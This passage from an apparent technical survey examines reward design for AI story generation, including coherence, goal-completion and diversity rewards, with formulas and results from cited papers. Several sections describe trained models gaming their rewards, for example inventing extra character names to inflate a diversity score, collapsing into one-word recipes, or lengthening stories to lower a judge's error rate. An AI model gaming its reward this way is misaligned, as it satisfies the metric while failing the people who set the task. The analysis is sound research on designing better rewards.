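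The chooser avoided this damage because it could not alter GPT-2's sentences, and readers preferred its stories to the untrained model's on every measure. Part of that advantage may come from length. The chooser's successful stories averaged fewer than five sentences, and the paper notes that its models' stories wandered further from the topic as they grew. The reported percentages also imply only about 30 comparisons for each pair of models. The paper's significance labels deserve little weight, because it marks almost every result as significant, including one in which the two models won equally often.

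The sample stories have the same weakness as the party. In one "admire" story, the chooser stopped at a sentence in which a character "believes that Blake will survive". "Believe" is in the admire class. A simpler chooser, without the graph, ended its story with two characters who do not believe a third, so even a negated verb appears to have satisfied the goal. For "discover", the same chooser added only one sentence to the prompt, in which a character "discovers the truth". The clusters were meant to prevent such one-step leaps. The method pruned candidates that skipped a cluster, but when no candidates remained, it fell back on the sentence with the highest estimated reward.

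### Goals and outlines in recent systems

Newer systems can state a goal in ordinary language and use another model to judge whether the story meets it. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives its generator an outline of the next part's key events and narrative goals, along with character profiles and the plot so far. A reward model compares two continuations and writes an analysis before choosing one. Its criteria include adherence to the outline, coherence and emotional engagement.

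Unlike a verb count, this reward model can distinguish adoring a party from completing a romance. It is also less certain, agreeing with human judgements 68% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Because it makes a single overall choice, it can still choose a lively continuation that ignores the outline. A designer who needs a particular ending would have to check for it separately.

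*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) trains a model to plan the next chapter, with a likelihood-based reward for the plan. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes a reward for completion, but it checks only that the story has the required length and ends with a set marker. This reward can keep a story from breaking off mid-sentence, but it doesn't depend on what happens in the final scene.

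A designer can also reward the shape of a plot without choosing its last event. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) used the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's five stages of narrative: a stable situation, a disruption, someone's recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new stability. An AI judge scored each text from 1 to 5. A text without a disruption got 1, and any other text got one more than its number of stages, up to 5. Four stages were enough for full marks, so that stories wouldn't lose points for beginning in the middle of the action or ending on a cliffhanger.

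The task was to rewrite the end of a five-sentence story after one event had changed. In one example, the change turns a girl's trip to Paris into a plane crash that kills everyone on board. A model trained to imitate human rewrites restored the original ending, in which the passengers visit museums and go shopping, which contradicts the crash. The model trained with the narrative reward described the discovery of the wreckage.

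Liu and colleagues evaluated the results with a different AI judge, which rated each story from 1 to 3 for logic, rational connection and completeness. Each story's score was the lowest of its three ratings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the narrative reward raised the average from 2.08 to 2.55. Imitation training reached 2.26, and human rewrites scored 2.81. A reward for overall quality reached 2.40, and the narrative reward also beat it with two other models. But the two rewards came from different judges, so the advantage may come from the judge rather than the narrative theory.

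In a blind comparison, one of the paper's authors preferred the narrative-trained model's story to the imitation-trained model's 72% of the time, even though the narrative-trained model had the lower average narrative score in that sample (4.58 against 4.82). Restoring the old ending kept all the stages of a plot even when the characters were dead. The narrative score was useful for training but was not enough to identify the better stories, and Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs other criteria too.

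In longer stories, a model has to keep track of several developments at once. In interactive fiction, *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script* (2026) counts an interaction as successful only if it makes the required plot progress without contradictions. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) has a model write novels from a fixed outline while maintaining a list of promises to the reader, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question. After each chapter, the model adds new promises and removes those it has fulfilled.

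This system requires no further training. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and stories of about 10,000 words, an AI judge found 6.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.2 when the model used a running summary instead. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary did slightly better, with 6.7 contradictions compared with the system's 6.8. Because the system also tracks characters and past events, these figures do not isolate the effect of the promises.

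A list of promises could provide a more detailed reward than the distance to a final verb. But a simple bonus for each fulfilled promise would encourage a policy to plant trivial mysteries and solve them at once, unless opening a promise carried a penalty as large as the bonus for resolving it. A further penalty for promises left open at the end would favour stories that resolve their plots. The policy could avoid this penalty most easily by making no promises, so the designer would still need another score to reward a plot worth resolving.

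## Turning coherence into a score

A story can reach its intended ending and still make little sense along the way. *CoheSentia* (2023) is a collection of machine-written texts with human coherence scores. Its raters considered a text coherent if it was well organised, made the writer's meaning clear and contained details relevant to its main subjects. Some raters read the whole text and then scored it from 0 to 100. Others judged each sentence before seeing the rest, then scored the whole text.

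These two procedures roughly match two kinds of coherence. Local coherence means that each sentence fits the one before it, while global coherence means that the plot, causes and characters stay consistent over the whole text. If a lighthouse keeper loses a hand in chapter 2 and ties a rope with both hands in chapter 30, every pair of neighbouring sentences may fit, but the story contradicts itself. Fidelity to the prompt is a separate requirement, since a coherent, well-written story about a baker is still wrong for a user who asked for one about a lighthouse. The story-continuation task in *Rewarding Creativity* requires all three.

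Coherence also differs from fluency, which means that the sentences are grammatical and natural, and from predictability, which is the probability a language model assigns to the words. Coherent stories tend to be fluent and fairly predictable, and predictability is much easier to compute, so many coherence scores end up measuring predictability instead. Three invented texts illustrate when this happens.

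- **The repeated sentence** is "The keeper climbed the stairs", forty times over.
- **The bland story** has a keeper who lights the lamp, watches a ship pass safely and goes to bed.
- **The flashback story** opens with a wreck on the rocks, goes back to the evening when the keeper left the lamp unlit, and returns to the wreck once the reader knows why.

A sound measure of coherence would score the repeated sentence low and both stories high, since the bland story is still coherent. It would not rank the bland story well above the flashback story just because the next sentence in the bland story is easier to guess.

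### Fit between one turn and the next

An early approach scored how well each turn of a conversation fitted the previous one. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot on film subtitles and then had two copies of it talk to each other. Their coherence reward for a reply a, given the previous two turns p and q, was

$$r_{\text{coh}} = \frac{1}{N_a}\log P(a \mid p, q) + \frac{1}{N_q}\log P_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

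N is the number of tokens in a turn and is included so that long turns gain no advantage. The first term is higher when the reply is expected. The second, the backward term, comes from a model trained in the opposite direction to estimate how probable the previous turn was given the reply. "I don't know" can follow almost any question, so it reveals little about which question came before, and its backward term is low. For a fixed q, the backward term tracks the mutual information between the two turns, which is how much more probable each makes the other.

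This reward had half the total weight. A quarter went to a reward for replies that were unlikely to prompt one of eight dull stock answers, such as "I have no idea". The last quarter went to the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between a speaker's consecutive turns, which equals 1 when the network represents the two turns identically. Similarity lowered the reward because the researchers wanted each turn to add something new, although a designer might expect similar turns to be a sign of coherence.

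Human judges compared the new model with one that used the mutual-information score alone. They preferred the new model's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the older model's 12%. For single replies, the figures were 40% and 36%, so nearly all the improvement was in keeping a conversation going.

The older model scored neighbouring turns without penalizing repetition. In one sample, both speakers say "See you later" again and again, because a farewell is a likely reply to a farewell in either direction. The new model had a repetition penalty, but it compared only a speaker's consecutive turns, so the model sometimes fell into longer loops in which the speakers kept asking each other's name and age. Li and colleagues also found that the model sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic, and they describe a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

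### Learning the right order

Another early approach relied on sentence order. *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2018) trained a scoring network on about 110,000 cooking recipes. The network learned to represent each recipe as differently as possible from the same recipe with its sentences reversed. It ignored word order within sentences, so it could learn only from the order of the steps. Reversal is a cruder contrast than shuffling because it moves almost every step far from its proper place.

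The trained network then scored a generated recipe S′ against the real recipe S for the same dish:

$$r = \cos\big(f(S'), f(S)\big) - \cos\big(f(S'), f(S_{\text{reversed}})\big)$$

Here f is the network's representation of a recipe. The score rises when the generated recipe is more similar to the real one in its original order than to the real one in reverse. A second version applied the same formula to runs of three to six sentences and gave each sentence its own reward.

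The sentence-level version worked much better. Bosselut and colleagues measured how closely the cooking actions in the generated recipes matched those in the real ones. A model without reinforcement learning scored 31.2. Giving every word the score for the whole recipe lowered this to 28.2, while sentence-level rewards raised it to 34.4.

Human judges compared how well recipes from different models linked their steps. They preferred a model rewarded for both sentence order and word overlap to one trained without reinforcement learning, by 45% to 38%. Against a model rewarded only for sharing words with the real recipe, the combined-reward model lost by 40% to 41%. Bosselut and colleagues say their reward helped with longer recipes, but its lead there on this question was 44.2% to 43.3%, which is consistent with 53 judgements against 52. The order reward may have helped in other ways, but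 these ratings don't show that it produced better-ordered recipes than rewarding word overlap alone.

Training on the order reward alone also produced degenerate text. Given the title "Chili Grits" and a list of ingredients, one model wrote a recipe consisting only of the word "Here." To counter this, the researchers gave the reward 97% of the weight in training and imitation of real recipes 3%. Leaving out the comparison with the reversed recipe caused a similar failure, with outputs such as "Serve."

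The trained model still made a subtler mistake. For a strawberry pie with a pre-baked shell, it filled the shell and put it in the oven. Most pies go into the oven at about that point, so the step followed the usual order but was wrong for this recipe.

### Whether a plan helps to predict the real next chapter

More recent work takes its evidence from published novels. Gurung and Lapata, in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, give a model a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how much the plan helps it to predict the chapter that the novelist actually wrote:

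$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

PPL is perplexity, y is the real chapter, x is the story information and a is the plan. If the perplexity is 20 without the plan and 19.7 with it, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%. Gurung and Lapata call these steps mild reward shaping, using "shaping" loosely. The low first threshold rewards small early gains, which matters because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's plans made prediction 0.06% worse on average.

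The policy learns only to plan. The frozen copy writes the new chapter from the plan, and the reward does not depend on that chapter. This makes the score hard to raise with smooth but empty prose, but the frozen copy could also turn an excellent plan into a chapter of identical sentences without changing the reward. The method assumes that a plan that helps predict a good chapter will also help write one.

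The researchers trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books, using GRPO with 16 plans per prompt. For the human evaluation, they took five chapters from each of four unseen books. People who worked in creative writing compared pairs of continuations, with one judgement per pair. The table shows how often they preferred the trained planner's chapters to those from three alternatives.

| Quality | No plan | Untrained planner | Model trained to imitate chapters |
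|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 89.5% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 84.2% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% | 88.9% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 90.0% |

The overall preference is encouraging, but the trained planner showed little gain over writing with no plan on the two questions closest to coherence. "Plot" asked whether events moved forward logically, and "characters" included whether the characters were consistent. The largest gains over no plan were in creativity and language. Each figure comes from at most 20 judgements, and the comparisons are not very consistent with each other. On plot, readers preferred the untrained planner to no plan 72.2% of the time and the trained planner to the untrained one 62.5% of the time, yet they barely preferred the trained planner to no plan. The imitation-trained model is a weak baseline because its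 chapters often broke down into repetition, even after the researchers removed the clearest cases.

Across 60 comparisons, the improvement score had a real but weak correlation (0.33) with readers' choices. Those choices reflected general preferences rather than coherence specifically. Gurung and Lapata stopped comparing generated chapters with the novelist's own because readers in early tests almost always preferred the novelist's.

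The model may also be able to game the reward through its plans. A bare list of the names and objects in a chapter could make its words easier to predict without explaining how events connect. The researchers set the KL penalty's coefficient to only one millionth, and some of the model's reasoning became heavily repetitive. They suggest that a larger penalty or more training data might help.

### The generator's own confidence

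All these scores need another model or a human text for comparison. A simpler option is to reward the generator for text to which it assigns high probability. Researchers had used such confidence rewards in mathematics, where answers to which a model assigns high probability are more often correct. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tried the idea on writing.

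*Lost in Stories* (2026), which introduces a test for contradictions in long AI-written stories, found that contradictions tend to occur where the model is less certain of the next token. This gives some reason to expect a score based on that certainty to capture coherence. But a score can predict errors in ordinary text and still fail once a policy trains on it.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on good writing and froze a copy. Before any correction, the reward for each token was the logarithm of its probability under that copy, and a text's reward was the average over its tokens. Suppose the copy gives "stairs" a probability of 0.5 and "tower" a probability of 0.2 after "The keeper climbed the". Their rewards are −0.69 and −1.61, so a policy that always chooses "stairs" has a higher average reward at this step than one that sometimes chooses "tower". The policy does best at every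 such step by always choosing the most likely token, so training pushes it towards stock phrases. Wang and colleagues call this effect triviality bias.

The correction adds a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely:

$$r = \log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

Here π_s is the token's probability after fine-tuning and π_b is its probability before. The last factor is positive for words typical of the good writing and negative for words that fine-tuning made rarer. The middle factor shrinks the correction for tokens that are already nearly certain. The following rewards are calculated from invented probabilities, using the paper's settings of k = 3 and λ = 2.

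| Token | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Word that fine-tuning favoured | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1.05 |
| Word that fine-tuning made rarer | 0.04 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −5.91 |
| Word in a sentence already repeated many times | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The less predictable word in the second row now scores higher than the common one. The correction has almost no effect in the last row, where the token is nearly certain.

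The researchers trained with GRPO, adding the dataset's reference text for the prompt to each group of eight rollouts. They argue that the reference text's score raises the group's average and so penalises trivial outputs, but this works only if the reference text scores higher than those outputs. The table shows some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tests of long writing, heuristic text generation (which includes continuing stories), and literature and the arts.

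| Model | Long writing | Heuristic generation | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7 | 76.3 | 54.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.1 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| With the uncorrected reward | 84.5 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| With the corrected reward | 86.3 | 86.4 | 67.8 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The uncorrected reward made heuristic generation slightly worse and lowered the literature score of DeepWriter-8B, an existing writing model, from 70.6 to 69.6. The corrected reward raised that score to 74.2. Using the correction without the log-probability term reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's long-writing score to 76.2, so the reward also needed that measure of raw confidence.

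AI judges gave all these scores, and the paper reports no human ratings. The tests also measure writing quality broadly, so richer wording could raise the scores without any change in coherence. In a separate check, three AI judges picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The uncorrected reward scored those sentences slightly lower than ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08), while the corrected reward scored them higher (−0.80 against −0.93).

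### The three texts against each score

The next table applies each score to the three texts. The chapter-prediction reward scores plans, so its row treats each text as a plan for the next chapter.

| Score | Repeated sentence | Bland story | Flashback story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between neighbours | High | High | Lower at each jump in time |
| Sentence order | Uncertain | High | Low if the reference is chronological |
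| Help in predicting the real chapter | Near zero | Low, unless the real chapter is similar | High only if the novelist made a similar jump |
| Uncorrected confidence | Very high | High | Lower at each jump |
| Corrected confidence | Very high | High, with less of an advantage | Depends on the fine-tuning texts |

The repeated sentence gets undeservedly high scores from the measure for neighbouring turns and both confidence rewards, because a language model that has just seen a sentence many times gives it a high probability. The repetition penalty in the dialogue reward may be too small to prevent this. If a repeated sentence has an average log-probability of −0.1 per token in each direction and a fitting new sentence has −2, the coherence term, at half weight, favours the repeat by 1.9. If the new sentence has a similarity of 0.5 to the previous one, the repetition penalty favours the new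 sentence by only 0.17.

Correcting the confidence reward doesn't solve the problem either. When a sentence is repeated until its tokens are nearly certain, it scores about −0.01, well above the average of −0.80 for the sentences that AI judges admired. Wang and colleagues derive an advantage for varied text in an appendix, but they leave out the penalty for less probable tokens and treat every correction as positive. Their training did not collapse into repetition, perhaps because a fine-tuned model rarely writes the same sentence forty times, and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. The flaw could matter more in a longer run or with a policy that already repeats itself.

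The sentence-order score is harder to predict here. Forty identical sentences read the same in both directions, so their order gives the network no information, and the score depends on how their words happen to compare with the reference. Bosselut and colleagues report that their reward discouraged repetitive phrases, but the one-word recipes show that texts with no real order could still score well. Chapter prediction resists repetition best, since repeating something forty times adds little information.

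The bland story scores high on fit, order and confidence because it is coherent, but these scores also rank it above the flashback story because it is more predictable. The corrected confidence reward narrows the gap by giving distinctive words a bonus. Chapter prediction doesn't favour bland stories, because a plan that lists what the frozen model already rated as likely barely changes the model's predictions, so it earns little reward.

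The flashback story shows the opposite error. When the story jumps from the wreck to the previous evening, the new sentence matches the last one poorly, and a score that compares only neighbouring sentences cannot add credit later for what the jump helps explain. A network trained to mark down reversed sequences is likely to penalise a story that moves from effect to cause. Chapter prediction would reward a planned flashback if the novelist had written one, but not an equally good flashback where the novelist kept to chronological order. The corrected confidence reward favours the jump only if the fine-tuning texts made such transitions more likely. If those texts made them less likely, the correction lowers the score further.

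### What long stories add

In a long story, any chapter can contradict any earlier one, so the number of pairs to check grows much faster than the number of chapters. Wan and Chen used 10 chapters for 10,000-word stories and 40 for 100,000-word stories. That increases the neighbouring pairs from 9 to 39, but all possible pairs from 45 to 780. According to *Lost in Stories*, most contradictions concern facts and timing, and they tend to appear around the middle, so a scorer that samples only the opening and the ending would miss many of them.

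Giving an AI judge the entire text doesn't solve this, because the judge fails to list every contradiction in a very long story. For an earlier version of Wan and Chen's system, the judge reported roughly 40% fewer errors per 10,000 words at 50,000 words than at 20,000, and the rate fell by a similar amount again by 100,000, with no sign that the writing had improved. A policy rewarded for a low error rate could therefore raise its score just by writing more.

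Scoring each chapter and averaging the results has a different weakness, which is that it can miss contradictions between chapters. The keeper's lost hand and his two-handed knot can appear in separate chapters that each deserve full marks. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compared ways of scoring whole novels, using 150 recent books and their average ratings on the review site Goodreads. It used Kendall correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and compare how two scores rank each pair of books. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlations with readers' ratings were as follows.

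| Method | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Average of chapter scores | 0.152 |
| Score based on a summary of the book | 0.134 |
| Score updated after each chapter | 0.109 |
| Whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.055 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.152 means the judge and the readers ranked about 58% of pairs the same way, when guessing would give 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model that Yang and Jin trained on readers' reviews reached 0.277, or about 64%. Averaging chapter scores worked at least as well as the other methods that used an untrained judge, but it still only weakly predicted how readers ranked whole works.

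This is only indirect evidence about coherence. Readers' ratings of a novel depend on much besides coherence, and editors have probably removed the worst contradictions from published novels. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models may judge better. A direct test would compare passage scores with a count of contradictions across the whole book.

Wan and Chen's own measure combines the two approaches. The judge reads the whole story but reports only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking that passage against everything earlier, so it has a similar amount of text to examine at every story length. When Wan and Chen planted explicit contradictions, the judge's ability to find them did not decline over a 100,000-word story.

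By this measure, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories from a running summary, contradictions rose from 9.2 per 10,000 words in the shortest stories to 11.8 in the longest. A separate AI score for writing quality stayed at about 9.0 on a 1-to-10 scale at every length. Training on that quality score would have given a policy almost no reward for removing the extra contradictions.

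## Turning creativity into a score

A coherent story can still be familiar to readers. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) starts from Runco and Jaeger's (2012) definition, under which a creative idea is both original and effective. The philosopher Margaret Boden's definition requires ideas to be new, surprising and valuable.

Both definitions combine novelty with value because neither quality is enough alone. As Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, random tokens are as varied as text can be, but useless. A murder mystery in which the detective gathers everyone in the library and accuses the butler may be competent but contain no new ideas.

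### Three kinds of novelty

Novelty can mean surprise within a text, difference from texts that already exist, or variety across a model's outputs.

Surprise depends on what the story so far has led the reader to expect. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* approximates surprise with how far a text's sentences diverge in meaning and with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is higher for less repetitive sequences. A text that changed the subject at random in every sentence would score well on both measures.

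Measuring how much a text differs from existing texts requires a set of texts to compare it with. *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks* describes a GPT-3.5 story in which a girl called Alice meets a white rabbit, a smiling cat and a wicked Queen of Hearts. The story might surprise a reader who doesn't know Lewis Carroll, but it isn't new. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. Nobody can compare a story with everything ever written, so Albalak and colleagues only check whether a response is new for the model, by comparing it with a sample of the model's earlier responses.

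Variety is a property of a set of outputs. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. Any one of these endings might seem reasonable, and readers can see how predictable it is only by comparing it with the other 99.

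To encourage variety, the designer has to reward each story for how much it differs from the others in its GRPO group. A scorer can't judge variety from a single story, and a variety score shared by the whole group cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

### Measures of variety and how to inflate them

The oldest measures count distinct phrases. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) count the distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of outputs, correcting for length. A policy can raise this count by using rare synonyms. For example, "The keeper lit the lamp" and "Old Marek kindled the great light" describe the same event but share almost no phrases.

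Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and a set's diversity is the average distance over all pairs. But embeddings also reflect length, format and style, so a policy can increase the distance by giving the same answer once in prose and once in bullet points.

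A designer can also have an AI judge label each story's genre, tone and characters' names, then count the labels. A policy can raise these counts by moving the same plot from a lighthouse to a space station and renaming the keeper. Counting labels per story can also give a different result from counting them across a set. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories averaged 3.45 genres each when people wrote without AI and 4.07 when AI did most of the creative work, but the AI-assisted stories relied more on popular genres such as fantasy and mystery.

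Xu and colleagues tested several measures against four people's judgements of whether two passages shared a plot event.

| Measure | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| How well the texts compress together | 0.07 |
| Distinct phrases | 0.23 |
| Phrase overlap (self-BLEU) | 0.33 |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.46 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 asked whether the event recurs | 0.85 |

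The test had only 20 pairs of passages, so the figures are rough, but the gap between GPT-4 and the phrase counts is large.

Their own measure, the Sui Generis score, uses the GPT-4 question. It splits a story into segments, has a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point, and finds the share that contain the segment's plot event. The score is a weighted average of the negative logarithms of these shares, with more weight on continuations that branch off early. An event that appears in 10 of the 20 continuations contributes 0.69, and one that appears in only one contributes 3.0. Across 159 segments, the scores correlated at 0.55 with readers' ratings of surprise.

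This reward would be expensive. Scoring a 500-word story takes 910 calls to a language model, which cost about $7 in 2025. Scoring the 512 stories in each training step of Baldo and colleagues' experiment would take about 466,000 calls and cost about $3,600.

### Whether preference training narrows a model's output

Ordinary reward maximisation does not encourage varied output. If one story scores 0.80 and another 0.79, the policy with the highest expected reward always writes the first. A KL penalty reduces this effect, but in the extreme case a policy writes about the same theme whatever the prompt.

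Kirk and colleagues gave early evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then with PPO and a reward model, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post had far fewer distinct phrases and were much closer together in embedding space. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety further, though it might have been expected to restore it.

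However, a measure of whether summaries contradicted one another showed no meaningful difference, and neither did initial tests on instruction following, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports reduced diversity in a different kind of task, such as associating words with colours.

Xu and colleagues found that plot events in model-written stories often recurred in a model's other attempts, while those in human-written stories rarely did. Events in stories by Llama 3 also recurred in continuations by GPT-4, so the repeated patterns are partly shared between models. Both models had been through preference training, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The score also favours human writers because it measures how much a story differs from what a model would write. In *Generative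 AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, writers given access to AI ideas also produced stories more similar to one another, although the increase was less than one point on a 100-point scale.

Part of the narrowing is what users asked for. A Reddit post has only a few main points, so good summaries of it should resemble each other, and a model that stops writing incoherent stories necessarily has a smaller range. Shypula and colleagues therefore count variety only among outputs of acceptable quality. For two stories with qualities V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, they use

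$$d = V_1 V_2 \,(1 - \text{similarity})$$

Suppose that preference training raises the quality of both stories from 0.5 to 0.8 and their similarity from 0.3 to 0.6. Raw variety falls from 0.7 to 0.4, but d rises from 0.175 to 0.256.

This pattern appeared on 100 creative-writing prompts, with an AI judge rating both quality and similarity. Compared with models trained only by imitation, preference-trained models had lower raw variety (by 2.4 standard deviations) but higher quality-adjusted variety (by 1.5). In a parallel test on programs, which were run to check whether they worked, preference-trained models wrote more duplicates among their working programs, but they wrote enough extra working programs to end up with more distinct ones.

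This answer works well for someone who samples many outputs and discards the bad ones. It is weaker when the earlier model already writes competently, because quality then has little room to improve and make up for the lost variety. It also doesn't explain the policeman's directions, because nobody asked for the second left.

### Adding or multiplying

A designer who wants both quality and diversity has to combine them into one number. The obvious choices are to add or multiply them.

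| Text | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent stock story | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Gibberish | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Good, fairly unusual story | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

The unusual story scores highest both ways, but the sum ranks gibberish above the competent stock story. If a GRPO group contained only the last two, training on the sum would make gibberish more likely. Doubling the weight on quality would prevent this, but it would also rank the stock story (1.9) above the unusual one (1.8).

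The product avoids both errors in this example because a high score on one measure cannot make up for a very low score on the other. An extra 0.1 of diversity adds 0.09 to the reward for a story with a quality of 0.9, but only 0.005 for gibberish with a quality of 0.05.

Multiplying quality by diversity has a less obvious weakness: only proportional changes matter. Embedding distances between fluent stories on the same prompt are often small, so a policy can double them fairly easily. If diversity rises from 0.12 to 0.24 while quality falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the product still rises from 0.108 to 0.12, whereas the sum would fall from 1.02 to 0.74.

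### Rewarding an even spread

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) add a story's quality and diversity scores. An AI judge and some simple rules check whether the story follows its prompt, is complete and contains no remarks about itself, such as "Here is your story". The quality score is the share of these three checks that the story passes. A text that is incoherent, ungrammatical, very repetitive or under 50 words gets −1. A story earns its diversity score only if it passes at least two checks, so gibberish earns no reward for being unusual.

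The diversity score averages four parts, for genre, style, tone and named entities. The judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral). The reward is highest when a group of ten stories spreads evenly over the categories. For tone, an even spread means three stories in two of the tones and four in the other. A story whose tone appears n times in the group scores

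$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|n-3|,\,|n-4|)}{6}$$

with a small deduction if too many tones have the same count. The formula gives the following scores.

| Sombre / neutral / humorous stories | Each sombre story | Each neutral story | Each humorous story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 8 / 1 / 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 / 4 / 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 / 3 / 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula works well when one tone dominates, but in the third row it gives the only humorous story the lowest score, because it penalises tones that are too rare as well as those that are too common. If tone were the only thing scored, GRPO would make humour less likely in a group that already has too little of it. The same can happen with style, but not with genre, where the ideal count is one or two. Training still raised the average share of tones present in a group from 60% to 83%, perhaps because most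 groups began with one dominant tone.

Names have no fixed list of categories, so their reward depends on how many of the other stories use the same ones. If a story contains a set Q of names, and g(v) of the ten stories contain name v, then

$$R_{\text{names}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{v \in Q}\frac{g(v)-1}{9}\right)^{5}$$

Suppose a story's two characters are Elara, who appears in seven of the ten stories, and Tobias, who appears only in this one. The story's score is (1 − 0.33)⁵ = 0.13. Adding eight passers-by with unique names raises the score to 0.71, although Elara is still there and the story is no better.

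The policy learned to do this. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report that the original model used 28 different names per group of ten stories, while a policy trained on this formula used 62. They then capped how many names could count in the average at the original model's usual number. With a cap of three, the passers-by would raise the score only to 0.28. In training, the cap brought the number of different names back to 26 per group and cut repeated names from 4.7 to 1.5.

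A loophole remains in the quality condition. A story that doesn't follow its prompt loses a third of a point but can still get the diversity score, in which genre and tone are worth up to a quarter each. A cheerful romance written for a horror prompt could therefore gain more than it loses. The policy seems to have made little use of this, since prompt adherence fell only from 99.7% to 98.1%.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on extracts from 150 books. They also tested the two stages separately and tried replacing the diversity score with embedding distance.

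| Model | Quality | Diversity score | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| Books only | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| Full reward only | 0.994 | 0.447 | 0.167 |
| Books, then full reward | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |
| Books, then reward with embedding distance | 0.959 | 0.486 | 0.230 |

Training on the books added more diversity than the reward did, but the model often left stories unfinished until reinforcement learning corrected this. The books also gave GRPO more varied stories to reinforce. Using embedding distance as the reward produced the largest distance of any model, but it left the stories less varied in tone and style than before reinforcement learning. Human-written stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, well above every model.

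Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also compared their method with Diversified DPO, which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2025. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. Diversified DPO favours good responses that differ from others to the same prompt. A third method, DQO, used a reward based on quality and embeddings. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on scales from 1 to 5.

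| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified DPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Even-spread reward | 4.02 | 3.87 |

Diversified DPO had the greatest embedding distance of all the models tested (0.236), but readers found its stories much less varied than those from the even-spread reward. The readers may have been unwilling to call a set of poor stories diverse. Only 1.7% of its stories were complete, perhaps partly because the researchers limited every story to 700 tokens and the method had learned from human stories that may have been longer. The readers did not rate the original model's stories, so their scores show that the even-spread reward did better than the two rival methods, but not that training improved the model.

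### Multiplying quality, diversity and deviation

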